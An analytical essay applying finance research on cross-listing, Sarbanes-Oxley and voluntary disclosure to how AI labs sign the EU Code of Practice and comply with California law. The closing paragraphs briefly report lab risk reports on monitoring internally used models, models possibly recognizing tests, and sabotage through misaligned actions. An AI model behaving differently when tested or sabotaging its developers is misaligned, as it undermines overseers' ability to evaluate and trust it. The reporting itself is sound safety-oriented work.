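The differences in medians were statistically significant for all three types, so the lighter listings probably had a small premium too. The overall premium remained after Doidge and colleagues controlled for sales growth, industry, and each country's legal tradition, accounting standards and stock market liquidity.

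They explained it with a version of the bonding theory. An owner with half a company's shares might take $100 million a year out of it for himself. If listing in New York limits him to $50 million, investors will finance projects worth $2 billion. At a discount rate of 10%, the money he gives up is worth $500 million. The company's shares gain $2.5 billion, from the projects and the money he no longer takes. Half of that gain is his, so he comes out $750 million ahead. But if the projects were worth less than $500 million, he would do better by not listing. This would explain why fewer than one in ten large foreign companies listed in the United States, although managers described the benefits as large and the costs as small.

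If listing restrains controlling owners, it should also make control less valuable. Some companies issue two classes of shares with different voting rights, and the shares with more votes usually cost more, partly because control lets an owner take benefits that other shareholders don't get. Doidge (2004), in *US cross-listings and the private benefits of control*, found that this voting premium was 43% lower in foreign companies on American exchanges than in those that had not cross-listed. A premium of 20% in a company that stayed at home would correspond to about 11% in a cross-listed one. The difference was larger for companies from countries that protected small investors poorly. When a company announced an American listing, both classes rose, but the class with fewer votes rose more. This is good evidence for bonding, because publicity alone should not favor the shares with fewer votes.

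The 37% premium may overstate how much an ordinary company could have raised its value by listing. The listed companies had on average almost six times the assets of the others, and they may have been better in ways the researchers could not measure. Share prices also moved much less when companies listed than the premium would suggest. Doidge and colleagues cite Miller, who found that shares gained about 1.15% beyond what the market explained when a company announced an American listing, and 2.63% for an exchange listing. They also cite Foerster and Karolyi, who found excess returns of 0.15% a week in the year before a listing and losses of 0.14% a week in the year after. Companies seem to list after they have done well, so much of the premium may already exist before they list.

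Doidge and colleagues accept that this could explain why listed companies are worth more, but not why the premium depends on how well a company's home country protects investors. Their statistical corrections for self-selection do not settle the matter, because the results varied with the factors they included. The estimated gap in q was statistically insignificant in one case, 0.65 in another and 1.79 in a third, which is more than the average q of the companies that listed only at home.

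The foreign companies that listed in New York were self-selected. In *Private benefits of control ownership and the cross listing decision* (2009), Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues studied more than 4,000 companies from 31 countries. They found that a company was less likely to list on an American exchange when its controlling shareholder held more of the votes, and when that shareholder's share of the votes exceeded their share of the profits by more. Owners with more to lose from scrutiny tended to stay away, which suggests that they took the American rules seriously. It also means that some of the premium reflects the kind of company that listed. A careless AI lab therefore could not expect the same reward as a careful one for adopting the same disclosure rules.

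### The other benefits of New York

Before bonding became a popular explanation, economists attributed the gains from cross-listing to market segmentation. When laws or costs keep foreigners from buying a company's shares, local investors carry all of its risk, so they pay less for the shares. A New York listing spreads the risk among more people and raises the price, even if nobody learns anything new about the company's honesty. Licht lists other benefits, including cheaper trading, publicity for the company's products, and shares it can use to buy American businesses or reward American employees.

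Doidge and colleagues argued that segmentation could not explain the premium they found. Barriers to foreign investment fell in the 1990s, which should have made a listing less useful, yet the number of listings rose sharply. Foreigners could already invest easily in Switzerland and Canada, but companies from those countries had some of the largest premiums. Companies from India and Turkey had no premium, and all of them had used private placements, which impose no disclosure duties.

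Bris, Cantale and Nishiotis (2006), in *A Breakdown of the Valuation Effects of International Cross-Listing*, tried to measure several benefits in the same companies. They found 20 companies that had two classes of shares but had listed only one in the United States. Both classes are claims on the same business, so news about it should move both prices, while a change in the ratio between the prices shows how the listing affected one class relative to the other. In 15 of the companies, foreigners could not buy the unlisted class, which typically carried more votes.

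Before the listing, the share class later listed in the United States cost about 45% more than the other class, on the logarithmic measure the researchers used. Afterwards the gap was about 15%. They attributed the fall to the listing opening up the market. Voting rights also lost value, as the bonding theory predicts, but this widened the gap, because it raised the relative price of the listed class, which usually had fewer votes. To compare the two effects, they calculated how far the listing moved the price gap for a change of one standard deviation, a measure of typical variation, in each factor. The gap moved by 17% of its own standard deviation for restrictions on foreign ownership and by 8.3% for voting rights. They concluded that opening up the market was worth more than twice as much as bonding.

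That ratio probably understates the value of bonding for companies that listed on an exchange. The listings date from 1987 to 1996, when markets were more segmented, and 15 of the 20 companies listed over the counter, where their disclosure duties barely changed. The method also misses any benefit that raises both share classes equally, and Doidge found that both gained. Still, a company that wanted foreign investors had a reason to list in New York regardless of its view of the SEC.

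### Law or reputation

Where strict rules did make companies more believable, the reason could have been the threat of legal penalties or the risk to their reputations. Shnitser (2010) wrote in the Yale Law Journal that much of the early research on this effect, known as bonding, took enforcement for granted and concentrated on comparing what the laws required.

Siegel (2005), in *Can foreign firms bond themselves effectively by renting US securities laws?*, found that neither the SEC nor minority shareholders had effectively enforced the law against cross-listed foreign companies. In Mexico, which he studied in detail, some insiders exploited this weakness and went unpunished. Other companies cross-listed, kept a clean reputation through an economic downturn, and then had privileged long-term access to outside finance. He concluded that reputation explained the success of cross-listings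 better than law did.

The SEC did not become much tougher later. *The SEC and International Corporations* (2017) examined every enforcement action against foreign companies in the five years on either side of a 2010 Supreme Court ruling and found that the agency was lenient. According to the article, this leniency could attract low-quality companies now that private investors have less power to sue.

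Siegel's result is partly encouraging for an AI lab facing small American fines, because companies that behaved well earned a reward even though the law was weak. But they earned it during a crisis, when others were cheating their investors. Signing up to the rules was not enough, since the insiders who exploited weak enforcement had signed up to the same ones. A lab might have to wait for its own crisis, such as a serious incident that it reports promptly even though doing so hurts it, before outsiders can tell it from a lab that only signed up to the rules.

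Licht, who holds that companies list in New York in spite of its rules, went further than Siegel. He argued that companies tend to favor exchanges in countries close to their own in geography and culture, where investors can judge them more easily. In his view, governance matters less, and when it does matter, it either deters companies from strict markets or leads regulators to relax their rules to attract them. He called this the avoiding hypothesis. The later finding that powerful controlling owners stay away from New York fits this hypothesis, but it fits bonding equally well, because a rule that constrains nobody would be useless as a bond. The two theories differ on the companies that do list, because if Licht is right, those companies and their investors would be at least as happy with weaker rules.

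For about forty years, American courts sometimes let people who had bought a foreign company's shares abroad join class actions, in which many investors sue together. The Supreme Court ended this in Morrison v. National Australia Bank by limiting the antifraud law to transactions in the United States. The ruling let researchers test whether the threat of such lawsuits had made foreign companies more believable. If it had, their shares should have fallen, and those of companies with most of their trading abroad should have fallen furthest.

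Licht, Poliquin and colleagues (2017), in *What Makes the Bonding Stick?*, measured how share prices reacted on 29 March 2010, when the justices' questions first showed which way they were leaning. They avoided the date of the written decision because congressional negotiators agreed on a major financial reform within a day of it. They had American share prices for 575 companies and home-market prices for 397. The cross-listed companies gained between 0.6% and 1.1% compared with similar companies that had no American listing. Other methods showed smaller gains or no significant change. In their home markets, companies with more of their trading outside the United States did better, although they lost the most exposure to American lawsuits. On some measures, companies from countries with weaker institutions also did better.

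The researchers then looked for slower damage. Foreign companies did not manipulate their earnings more, change auditors more often or surprise investors more often with their results. The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices for their shares, which tends to widen when investors suspect that others know more than they do, stayed the same. Bondholders didn't react either, and investors did not move their trading to the United States to keep the right to sue. The researchers offer two explanations: class actions may cost companies more than they are worth to investors, or the threat of them may hide the signals that well-run companies send in other ways. However, Naughton and colleagues found that foreign companies listed in the United States made fewer voluntary disclosures after the ruling, which the researchers call puzzling. That result is a reason not to conclude that nothing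 changed.

The Morrison ruling changed only part of what a New York listing involved. Companies still had to file reports, investors who bought in the United States could still sue, and Congress acted to preserve the government's power to bring cases. The results of the Morrison test are strong evidence that class actions by investors abroad did not produce the premium, but they do not show what would have happened to share prices if the companies had been free to stop reporting.

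Some foreign companies were cross-listed without choosing to be, because a 2008 SEC rule change let American banks create Level I receipts for a company without its involvement. In *The Impact of Cross-Listing on Corporate Governance*, Brockman, Salas and Zagorchev followed 454 of these companies and scored them on 41 features of good governance, such as how they choose directors and check their accounts. A year before the listing, the companies had on average 45% of the features, compared with 69% for similar American companies. Afterwards their governance became more like that of the American companies and less like that of similar companies at home, though no American rule required it. The researchers estimate that this raised the companies' value by about 1.5%, a small fraction of the 37% premium. Because the companies did not choose to list, the estimate avoids the main source of self-selection.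 However, it compares only the year before the listing with the year after, and for many of the companies that period included the financial crisis.

The bonding theory still has defenders. Karolyi (2012), in *Corporate governance, agency problems and international cross-listings*, argued that theories about weak governance and poor information had displaced the older idea of investment barriers for good reason, because researchers had generally become dissatisfied with it. But according to Licht and colleagues, Karolyi also wrote that there was no proper verdict yet on the "purer", legal form of bonding, and that researchers first needed to understand better how different countries enforce their laws. The best evidence for bonding, the lower price of votes and the reluctance of powerful owners to list, shows that a New York listing constrained insiders, but not that courts were responsible.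 The evidence on enforcement suggests that courts did little to constrain them.

### Strict rules without New York

A lab that volunteered for strict disclosure would be in much the same position as a company that adopts demanding accounting standards but lists only at home. Many companies chose to follow International Accounting Standards (IAS), which usually require more disclosure than national rules, before the European Union made them compulsory for listed companies in 2005. These companies accepted stricter disclosure without becoming subject to the SEC or American courts.

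Karamanou and Nishiotis (2008), in *Disclosure vs. Legal Bonding*, used data for 2000 from 37 countries to compare companies that had adopted International Accounting Standards (IAS) with foreign companies listed on American exchanges. Both groups had a higher Tobin's q (market value relative to the replacement cost of assets) than companies that had done neither. The IAS adopters were also worth more than companies whose shares traded over the counter in the United States, which had an American presence but no new disclosure duties. The researchers reasoned that American law could have added at most the difference in value between the exchange-listed companies and the IAS adopters, and they found no significant difference. Investors did value growth opportunities more highly in the exchange-listed companies. The researchers interpret this to mean that American law restrained owners better,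 but that its costs cancelled out the benefit.

This is the most encouraging finance result for voluntary disclosure, but companies that choose stricter accounting standards may be better companies anyway. A comparison made in a single year cannot show whether they became more valuable after adopting the standards.

*Adopting a Label* (Daske, Hail and colleagues, 2013) studied companies that switched to international accounting standards. It separated "serious" adopters, which changed their approach to reporting more broadly, from "label" adopters, which did not. On average, a voluntary switch often made no difference to how easily investors could trade a company's shares or to its cost of capital, and the average effects looked modest next to those of an American listing. But trading became easier and capital cheaper around serious adoptions, while neither happened around label adoptions.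 The pattern was similar when governments made the standards compulsory.

Investors could therefore often tell the two groups apart, even though both claimed to follow the same standards. Investors see new accounting figures every year and can compare them with the cash a company generates. Readers of an AI lab's safety framework have much less to check it against. According to the study, the standard itself also shouldn't get too much credit, because serious adopters were changing other things at the same time. A lab that adopted the EU Code while expanding its safety staff and publishing more test results might win trust mainly because of the staff and the results.

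Brazil instead let companies choose a stricter tier at home. In December 2000 the São Paulo stock exchange created the Novo Mercado, or "new market", for companies willing to promise more than Brazilian law required. They could issue only voting shares, had to publish accounts that met international or American standards, and had to let small shareholders sell at the same price as the controlling owner if control changed hands. Disputes went to arbitration, so investors avoided the slow Brazilian courts. Each company made these promises in a contract with the exchange, which made them binding even though no statute required them.

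The Novo Mercado nearly failed at first, and only a couple of companies had joined by the end of 2002. From 2004, many companies going public chose it, and by the end of the decade it had about a hundred members. Most older companies stayed out, since their owners would have had to give votes to shareholders who had none. The founders of new companies needed outside money and had less to give up, which is the pattern the bonding theory predicts. Members can also stop a voluntary standard from getting stricter. When the exchange proposed tighter rules in 2010, member companies voted down several of them, including a requirement to have an audit committee. Labs that signed a voluntary AI code could do the same if changes to it needed their approval.

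### Who gained most, and for how long

In Doidge and colleagues' sample, the companies with the largest premiums were growing quickly, belonged to industries that investors valued highly, and had raised money through an exchange listing. Investors also valued sales growth in listed companies more highly when the company came from a country with weak shareholder rights. This suggests that the premium was largest where a company needed outside money and the law in its home country gave investors little reason to provide it. The premium was also larger for companies from countries with efficient courts, which the researchers had not clearly expected. They suggest that investors may need courts in the company's home country to enforce the rights that an American listing gives them. Canada doesn't easily fit the pattern, because its companies had some of the largest premiums even though its law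 already protected shareholders well.

Litvak found a premium in a much narrower group, the companies that did an above-median share of their trading in the United States. She matched 1,073 cross-listed companies with similar companies from the same countries and followed them from 1995 to 2006. The others had no premium, even at Level III, where disclosure and legal risk were greatest. Since the duty to disclose does not depend on where investors trade, she concluded that disclosure could not explain the difference. Lawsuit risk did not explain it either, because potential damages depend on the absolute amount of American trading, while the premium depended on the American share of the total. Her results point to the effect of joining the American market, and the listed companies' share prices also began to move with the New York indices.

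Litvak found that the premium for individual companies under the full American rules fell sharply after they listed and had almost disappeared after the sixth year. Her paper is a preliminary draft, and its later years include the higher costs that came with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Still, if investors pay more because the rules prevent theft, they should keep paying more for as long as the rules apply. A fading premium is more consistent with companies listing at their peak, or with a burst of attention that wore off. Karamanou and Nishiotis cite later work by Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, who found a premium in every year from 1990 to 2005. Both findings can be true if newly listed companies kept replacing those whose premium had faded.

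Nobody has measured how much of the premium came from bonding, but comparing types of listing gives a rough upper limit. The average gap in q was 0.49 for companies listed on exchanges and 0.11 for those that traded over the counter. Strict disclosure rules and American law can account for at most the difference of 0.38, which also reflects the busier trading and greater prestige of an exchange and the higher quality of the companies that chose one. The actual effect of bonding is probably well below this limit, and it seems to have come mostly from disclosure and reputation, with little from the courts. The companies that benefited most needed outside money and came from countries whose own rules investors didn't trust. Among AI developers, the closest match is a little-known lab from a country with weak oversight.

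## Why the gain was disputed after Sarbanes-Oxley

In July 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) put foreign companies on American exchanges under much stricter rules than the ones they had accepted when they listed. Researchers have disagreed ever since about whether the cross-listing premium persisted. A lab that promised to follow the strictest AI rules could likewise see them tightened later.

### What the Act required, and of whom

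Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SOX) after accounting frauds at the energy trader Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Chief executives and finance chiefs had to certify their companies' financial reports personally, and could go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones. The board's audit committee, which oversees the outside accountants, had to consist of independent directors. Section 404 required managers to assess the company's internal controls, the procedures that keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, and required an outside auditor to check them.

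*Going Dark After SOX* (2015), a research summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, reports that more than 1,300 foreign companies were reporting to the SEC at the time. Many had come to rely on the SEC's exemptions for foreigners. The Act shocked them, and some threatened to delist, according to Shin's *The Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 on Foreign Issuers*.

In theory, SOX could have raised or lowered the premium. It raised compliance costs for every company, but it also made dishonest managers easier to catch, which should have made an American listing a stronger bond. If investors thought the extra protection was worth more than it cost, the premium should have risen.

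SOX offers an unusually good test because it bound foreign companies listed on a U.S. exchange (Levels II and III) but not those whose shares traded in the United States over the counter (Level I) or through private placements. Both groups faced the same stock market and news, so any difference in how their values changed could be due to the Act.

The test has one weakness, which is that most of the data on SOX and the premium end before July 2007. Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2007) report in *Has New York Become Less Competitive in Global Markets* that the SEC postponed the internal-control rules for foreign companies three times, the last time to financial years ending in that month. The data therefore show what investors expected of these rules, the costliest part of the Act, before most foreign companies had any experience of them.

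### Evidence that the premium shrank

*Sarbanes-Oxley and the Cross-Listing Premium* (Litvak, 2007) compared company values at the end of 2001 and the end of 2002. Share prices fell around the world in 2002, so Litvak looked at whether companies covered by SOX lost more than others. The table shows the average changes in logarithms, which are close to percentage changes.

| Foreign companies | Covered by SOX? | Change in Tobin's q | Change in market-to-book ratio |
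|---|---|---|---|
| Listed on an American exchange or sold shares to the public | Yes | −17.1% | −23.7% |
| Traded over the counter or in private placements | No | −6.7% | −9.6% |
| Not traded in the United States | No | −9.9% | −9.7% |

The covered companies' q fell 7.2 points more than that of companies with no American listing, and about 10 points more than that of the exempt companies. The exempt companies did slightly better than those with no American listing, so investors had not turned against American markets in general.

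Investors might still have lost faith in American corporate governance because of the scandals that led to SOX. Litvak tested this in an earlier study of daily share prices. The share prices of covered companies fell on days when the news suggested that SOX would fully apply to foreign companies, and rose on a day when it suggested that the SEC would be flexible. They did not react significantly to the WorldCom scandal. This is good evidence that investors disliked the Act itself.

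The result depends partly on the method. When Litvak paired each covered company with a similar one from the same country and industry, the fall in q was small and statistically insignificant. This test used only 221 pairs, so it may have been too weak to detect the effect.

The largest losses were in companies that were small, profitable or risky, and in those that already disclosed a lot. In France, the q of covered companies fell by 40%, compared with 17% for other companies. In Canada, it fell by 19%, compared with 5%. In South Korea and Israel, covered companies did better than the rest. Most other countries had too few companies for a clear result. The pattern makes sense if SOX cost every company something but mainly helped those whose investors had reason to distrust them.

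Litvak warned that investors might have changed their minds after 2002. In a preliminary draft, *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* (2007), she followed 340 covered companies and 591 exempt ones month by month from 1990. She matched each with a company from the same country that had been about equally likely to list in the United States, based on size, industry, growth, profits, debts and risk.

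In January 2002, the average covered company's q was 0.12 higher than its match's. By September, after the SEC first announced that SOX applied to foreign companies, it was 0.02 lower than its match's. The gap recovered to 0.09 by March 2004 but had almost disappeared by the end of 2005.

However, these figures also show that much of the decline had nothing to do with SOX. The average gap halved from 0.116 in 1999 to 0.057 in 2001, before Congress acted. Litvak also estimates that the premium fell by about 30% for covered companies after SOX and by about 20% for exempt ones, so only the difference of about 10 percentage points can plausibly be attributed to the Act.

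Xi Li, an accounting researcher at HKUST, studied share prices and companies that left U.S. markets. *An Examination of the Impact of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act*, an early version of the study, reported that foreign companies covered by the Act lost about 10% beyond what market movements explained as Congress passed it and regulators put it into effect. Their shares fell in the United States and at home. Foreign companies on the Pink Sheets, an over-the-counter market exempt from the Act, were unaffected. Better-governed companies generally lost more.

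Many more foreign companies also "went dark" after SOX, voluntarily delisting and ending their duty to report to the SEC. Another version, *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and Cross-Listed Foreign Private Issuers*, found that before SOX, a company's shares fell when it announced it was leaving, but after SOX they rose. Investors had apparently seen departure as a loss of protection or a sign of trouble, and now saw it as a saving. This change is hard to explain unless staying had become more expensive.

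Li then looked at how the companies fared after they left. According to HKUST, he reasoned that if the American rules had been restraining managers, governance should have worsened once the rules no longer applied. Companies that left before SOX showed mixed changes in governance, while those that left afterwards improved on every measure of governance and growth. Li took this as weak support for legal bonding. But the companies that left were those that gained least from staying, so their results are little evidence about the majority that stayed.

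Li (2014), *The Sarbanes–Oxley act and cross-listed foreign private issuers*, concluded that the costs of SOX significantly exceeded its benefits for foreign companies in both the short and long term.

In *The Impact of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on Shareholders and Managers*, Duarte, Kong and colleagues (2014) concluded that insiders of foreign companies believed SOX made it harder and more expensive to take money from small shareholders, while outside investors on average believed the Act helped them. This conflicts with Li's 10% loss, but it could explain why companies avoided New York even if the rules were good for small shareholders. Insiders decide where a company lists, so a fall in listings does not show that the rules failed small shareholders.

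### Evidence that the premium survived

Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz, whose earlier study had measured a large premium in 1997, then estimated it for every year from 1990 to 2005. For each year, they compared foreign companies on American exchanges with thousands of companies that had no foreign listing, controlling for sales, growth, industry and country. They found a statistically significant premium in all sixteen years. It averaged 17.5% up to 2001 and 14.3% from 2002 to 2005, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also did not find a larger fall among companies from countries that protected shareholders well.

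The test could have missed a moderate fall, though, because it compared twelve yearly estimates with only four. A drop from 17.5% to 14.3% would be a loss of almost a fifth of the premium. The study makes it unlikely that SOX destroyed the premium, but it doesn't rule out the smaller loss that Litvak found.

Doidge and colleagues also compared New York with London, which had attracted many foreign companies and where SOX did not apply. Foreign companies listed in London had no premium in any year. Most did not have to follow Britain's corporate governance code or explain why they didn't. A London listing offered a large market and prestige with lighter duties, so the lack of a premium there is some of the best evidence that strict rules mattered in New York. The published version, *Has New York become less competitive than London in global markets*, kept this conclusion.

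The number of foreign companies on American exchanges fell from 960 in 2000 to 866 in 2005, which many commentators blamed on Sarbanes-Oxley. But the number also fell on London's Main Market, from 491 in 1997 to 327 in 2005. London gained only on its Alternative Investment Market (AIM), which is meant for small companies and has very light rules. The typical foreign company that joined AIM had assets of about $11.5 million, compared with at least $600 million for the typical one that joined an American exchange, so few AIM companies would ever have listed in New York.

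To check whether companies had started to avoid New York, the researchers modeled which companies listed there between 1990 and 2001 and applied the model to later years. For 2002, it predicted that at most 3.7% of eligible companies would have an American exchange listing, but 7.2% did. The researchers concluded that SOX had not driven companies away, and that fewer companies now had the size and growth that used to lead to a listing.

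This is weaker evidence than the yearly premiums, because a forecast that misses by half in its first year cannot reliably detect a modest shortfall. When the researchers based the model on 1997 to 2001 instead, a shortfall of about one percentage point appeared in 2004 and two points in 2005, though London's shortfall grew as well. They also acknowledged that companies may have stayed only because it was so hard to end their duties to the SEC. Companies that wanted to leave but could not would have counted as evidence that New York was still attractive.

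Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008), in *Regulation and Bonding*, avoided this problem by studying only new listings. They collected every foreign listing on American and British exchanges from 1995 to 2006, including those of small companies. They then estimated how companies chose between the two countries. Large companies choosing between an American exchange and London's Main Market behaved no differently after SOX. Small companies choosing between Nasdaq and AIM became less likely to pick Nasdaq.

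They then used companies' choices before SOX to predict where later companies would list. Those that unexpectedly chose London were smaller and less profitable than those that listed on comparable American exchanges, came disproportionately from developed countries, and were more likely to use an auditor outside the five largest firms. Together they were worth about $36.5 billion. A smaller group, worth about $24.6 billion, unexpectedly chose the United States. These companies were larger and more profitable than the average London listing and came almost entirely from emerging markets.

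These results fit the bonding theory well. Stricter rules drove away small companies, for which compliance was expensive, and attracted strong companies from countries whose own rules investors didn't trust. But the study covers only companies that listed in one of the two countries, so it doesn't include any that gave up on listing abroad because of SOX.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measure from different starting points. Litvak's first paper covers only 2002, the year of the shock, so its result could reflect an overreaction. The New York and London study compares the average for the four years after SOX with the twelve years before. In Litvak's monthly figures, the average gap in 2003 (0.049) was close to that in 2001 (0.057) but less than half of that in 1999 (0.116). The early loss is therefore small when measured from 2001 and large when measured from 1999.

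The two studies also compared the covered companies with different groups. Litvak subtracted the change at exempt foreign companies that traded in the United States, which isolates the Act's effect better than a comparison with companies at home. Doidge and colleagues measured the premium against all companies without a foreign listing and used statistical controls to make them comparable. Litvak suspects that her closer matching explains the different results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because by her own account their data showed covered companies gaining on exempt ones from 2003 to 2005.

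The studies also covered different companies. Doidge and colleagues left out companies with assets below $100 million, the ones Piotroski and Srinivasan found most likely to avoid Nasdaq. The Doidge sample also changed every year, so a company that lost its premium and delisted no longer pulled down the average for listed companies. Litvak's longer study followed a fixed set of companies with financial data for every year from 2000 to 2004, so it also left out many that disappeared.

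Finally, the studies measured different things, so their figures can't be subtracted from one another. Tobin's q changes with growth prospects as well as with trust. Li's 10% is a share-price reaction to news, so it reflects investors' expectations, which can be wrong.

SOX most likely reduced the value of an American listing for small and well-governed foreign companies, had little effect on most large ones, and may have helped some growing companies from countries with weak rules. The average loss was probably below 10%, and the listing premium remained.

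### Easier exit under Rule 12h-6

Five years after SOX, the SEC made it easier for foreign companies to leave the US reporting system. The old rules fitted Edward Rock's image of a lobster trap well, because they made leaving hard. A foreign company that delisted from an exchange still had to report to the SEC if it had 300 or more shareholders living in the United States. To count them, it had to include US customers of any bank or broker in the world that held its shares. Even a company that fell below the limit could only suspend its reports, and had to resume them if the number rose again.

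The SEC adopted Rule 12h-6 in March 2007, and it took effect that June. *Benefits of International Cross-Listing and Effectiveness of Bonding* explains that the rule let a foreign company permanently end its reporting duties if American trading made up no more than 5% of its worldwide trading over a recent twelve-month period, however many American shareholders it had. The company also had to have reported to the SEC for at least a year, made no registered sale of shares in the United States in the past year, and kept its main listing abroad.

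A company with 20% of its trading in New York would fail the 5% test at first. But if it delisted, its American trading would shrink to almost nothing, and it could end its disclosure duties after twelve months. In practice, nearly any foreign company could now leave after about a year.

If companies were believed partly because leaving was difficult, the rule that made leaving easier should have hurt those whose investors depended on American protection. Fernandes, Lel and Miller (2010) tested this in *Escape from New York* and found that the market reacted negatively to the news that companies from countries with weak disclosure and governance could opt out more easily. They concluded that shareholders of foreign companies placed significant value on American securities rules, especially where protection at home was weak. *Escape from New York* also documents an unprecedented number of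 departures after the rule. Many of the companies that left had previously faced class actions or SEC enforcement.

The market's reaction to the announcement of Rule 12h-6, which let foreign companies end their reporting duties altogether, is some of the clearest evidence in the debate that investors valued the rules themselves. The announcement changed only how firmly a company was bound by those rules, not its business, its access to New York or the attention it received from analysts. The Morrison ruling, which removed only some investors' right to sue, did not hurt foreign companies' shares.

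*Benefits of International Cross-Listing and Effectiveness of Bonding* used data from 1995 to 2009 to measure the effect on companies that stayed. It found that the premium for companies on American exchanges fell from 23.4% before 2007 to 9.8% afterwards. Companies that traded over the counter had a smaller premium, which did not change. The premium fell by about 17 points for companies from countries with weak investor protection and by about 5 points for the rest. Although 277 of the 320 companies on the exchanges before the rule were still there at the end of 2009, investors seem to have valued companies less because they were free to leave.

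The financial crisis began in the same year and could also explain the decline. The premium of over-the-counter companies did not change, which is evidence against that explanation but does not rule it out. The researchers found that most of the decline came from the value investors put on listed companies' growth opportunities, which a crisis would also reduce.

They therefore looked at the voting premium in companies with two classes of shares, as Doidge's 2004 study had done. Before 2007, this premium was about 30% lower in foreign companies on American exchanges than in those without a cross-listing. Afterwards the gap narrowed significantly, because the premium rose in the exchange-listed companies and hardly changed elsewhere. The gap narrowed more where investor protection at home was weak. A general crisis should have affected all three groups, so this is better evidence than the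 cross-listing premium, though it covers only 157 cross-listed companies, including those that traded over the counter.

The study also found that companies cross-listed on American exchanges were worth 16% to 20% more than companies without a cross-listing in each year from 2003 to 2006. This supports Doidge and colleagues' view that most of the premium survived Sarbanes-Oxley, although the study used a similar method to theirs and also left out small companies.

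### Four causes that are easy to confuse

Four separate causes affected foreign listings after 2002, though commentators often blamed SOX for all the changes. Each cause would call for a different response from anyone designing a voluntary disclosure regime, including one for AI labs.

Higher compliance cost is a well-supported explanation for small companies. Small companies were the ones that avoided Nasdaq, and Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley, in *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, found that small American companies also left the stock market in the year after the Act. The reversal in how share prices reacted to departures also supports this explanation. For large companies, the cost of paperwork cannot explain losses as big as those Li found. *Benefits of International Cross-Listing and Effectiveness of Bonding* puts the cost of SEC reporting after SOX at up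 to $1 million a year. At a discount rate of 10%, that is worth $10 million today, or about 0.5% of the $1.9 billion value of a typical exchange-listed company in Litvak's longer study. Even at five times that cost, the loss would be under 3%.

If large companies did lose about 10%, something else must have caused most of it, such as managers' fear of prosecution. Litvak found larger losses among riskier companies and suggested that the Act discouraged them from taking worthwhile risks. The studies cannot show which parts of the Act caused the losses. Litvak proposed that the SEC let foreign companies either follow each provision or publicly explain why not, so that share prices would reveal which provisions investors valued.

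The weakest explanation is that other countries improved their own protection for investors, so an American listing added less even if nothing changed in New York. Piotroski and Srinivasan found that EU companies became more likely to choose London after SOX, and they think this is probably because Europe adopted international accounting standards, which made London cheaper for them. But those standards became compulsory only in 2005, so they cannot explain the losses of 2002. Litvak found that companies from well-governed countries lost most, which shows that good home rules made SOX less useful, but not that those rules had improved. None of these studies measured changes in home rules and linked them to the premium.

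The easier-exit explanation has good support, especially from the price reactions to Rule 12h-6 and the rising price of votes. It can explain losses around 2007 and later, but not the drop in 2002, when the old exit rules were still in force. Easier exit made companies' commitment to the rules less binding, which hurt those that investors had the most reason to doubt, whereas the cost of complying with stricter rules hurt companies that were already trustworthy.

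Much of the fall in listings came from a change in the mix of companies. Listings fell in London as well as in New York, and the companies without a foreign listing were smaller than before. Piotroski and Srinivasan attribute nearly half of the shift from American to British exchanges to the kinds of companies that were listing and the preferences such companies had before SOX. But the change in mix cannot explain why the same companies lost value in 2002, or why exempt companies lost less.

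## What the labs have done so far

Foreign companies that disliked New York's rules could stay out, but the large AI labs can't easily stay out of Europe or California. The best evidence of their attitude to strict disclosure is therefore what they do when the law leaves them a choice. They could sign the EU Code of Practice or refuse, and support new disclosure laws or lobby against them. Some have also let outsiders inspect them when no law required it.

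### Who signed the EU Code

According to the European Commission's list, 21 companies had signed the whole Code by September 2026, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French lab Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the big Chinese developers, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not sign.

The companies with doubts complained about cost and legal risk. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright rules an overreach. Google signed the Code, though its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that some requirements could expose trade secrets. xAI's choice suggests that labs find rules about catastrophic risk easier to accept than those about documentation and copyright. If so,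 signing only the safety chapter is weaker evidence that a lab can be trusted, because the lab gives up less.

OpenAI's signature is also weak evidence that it can be trusted, because a careless lab with the same customers would have had the same reasons to sign. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* announced in July 2025 both the company's intention to sign and a campaign to build data centers in Europe and work with European governments. It described EU countries as among the company's top markets and said the Code reinforced safety measures the company already took.

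### No promise to follow the rules everywhere

No frontier lab appears to have said that it applies the EU Code, or the framework it published under SB 53, everywhere it does business. In its statement, OpenAI links signing the Code to providing secure models for Europeans. It also says it hopes people everywhere will benefit from its technology, but that does not commit it to sending a Model Report to anyone outside Europe.

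A lab could make a wider promise partly binding by writing it into its Californian framework. Anthropic instead wrote a separate "frontier compliance framework" for the new law, alongside its existing Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, that the separate framework is weaker than the policy and contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility.

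With two documents, Anthropic can keep its more ambitious promises in the one where breaking them would mainly damage its reputation. This is a single case, but Anthropic is the most vocal lab in favor of strict rules, so others would probably do the same. Legal bonding seems to make labs promise less, as lawyers would advise.

Labs have shared more of the information that they can publish on their own terms, including assessments of internal use that California would let them submit confidentially. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers some unreleased models, describes how the company monitors the models it uses internally, and lists ways its own assessment could be wrong. One is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

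Anthropic had started publishing such reports before any law required them. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would help cause a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

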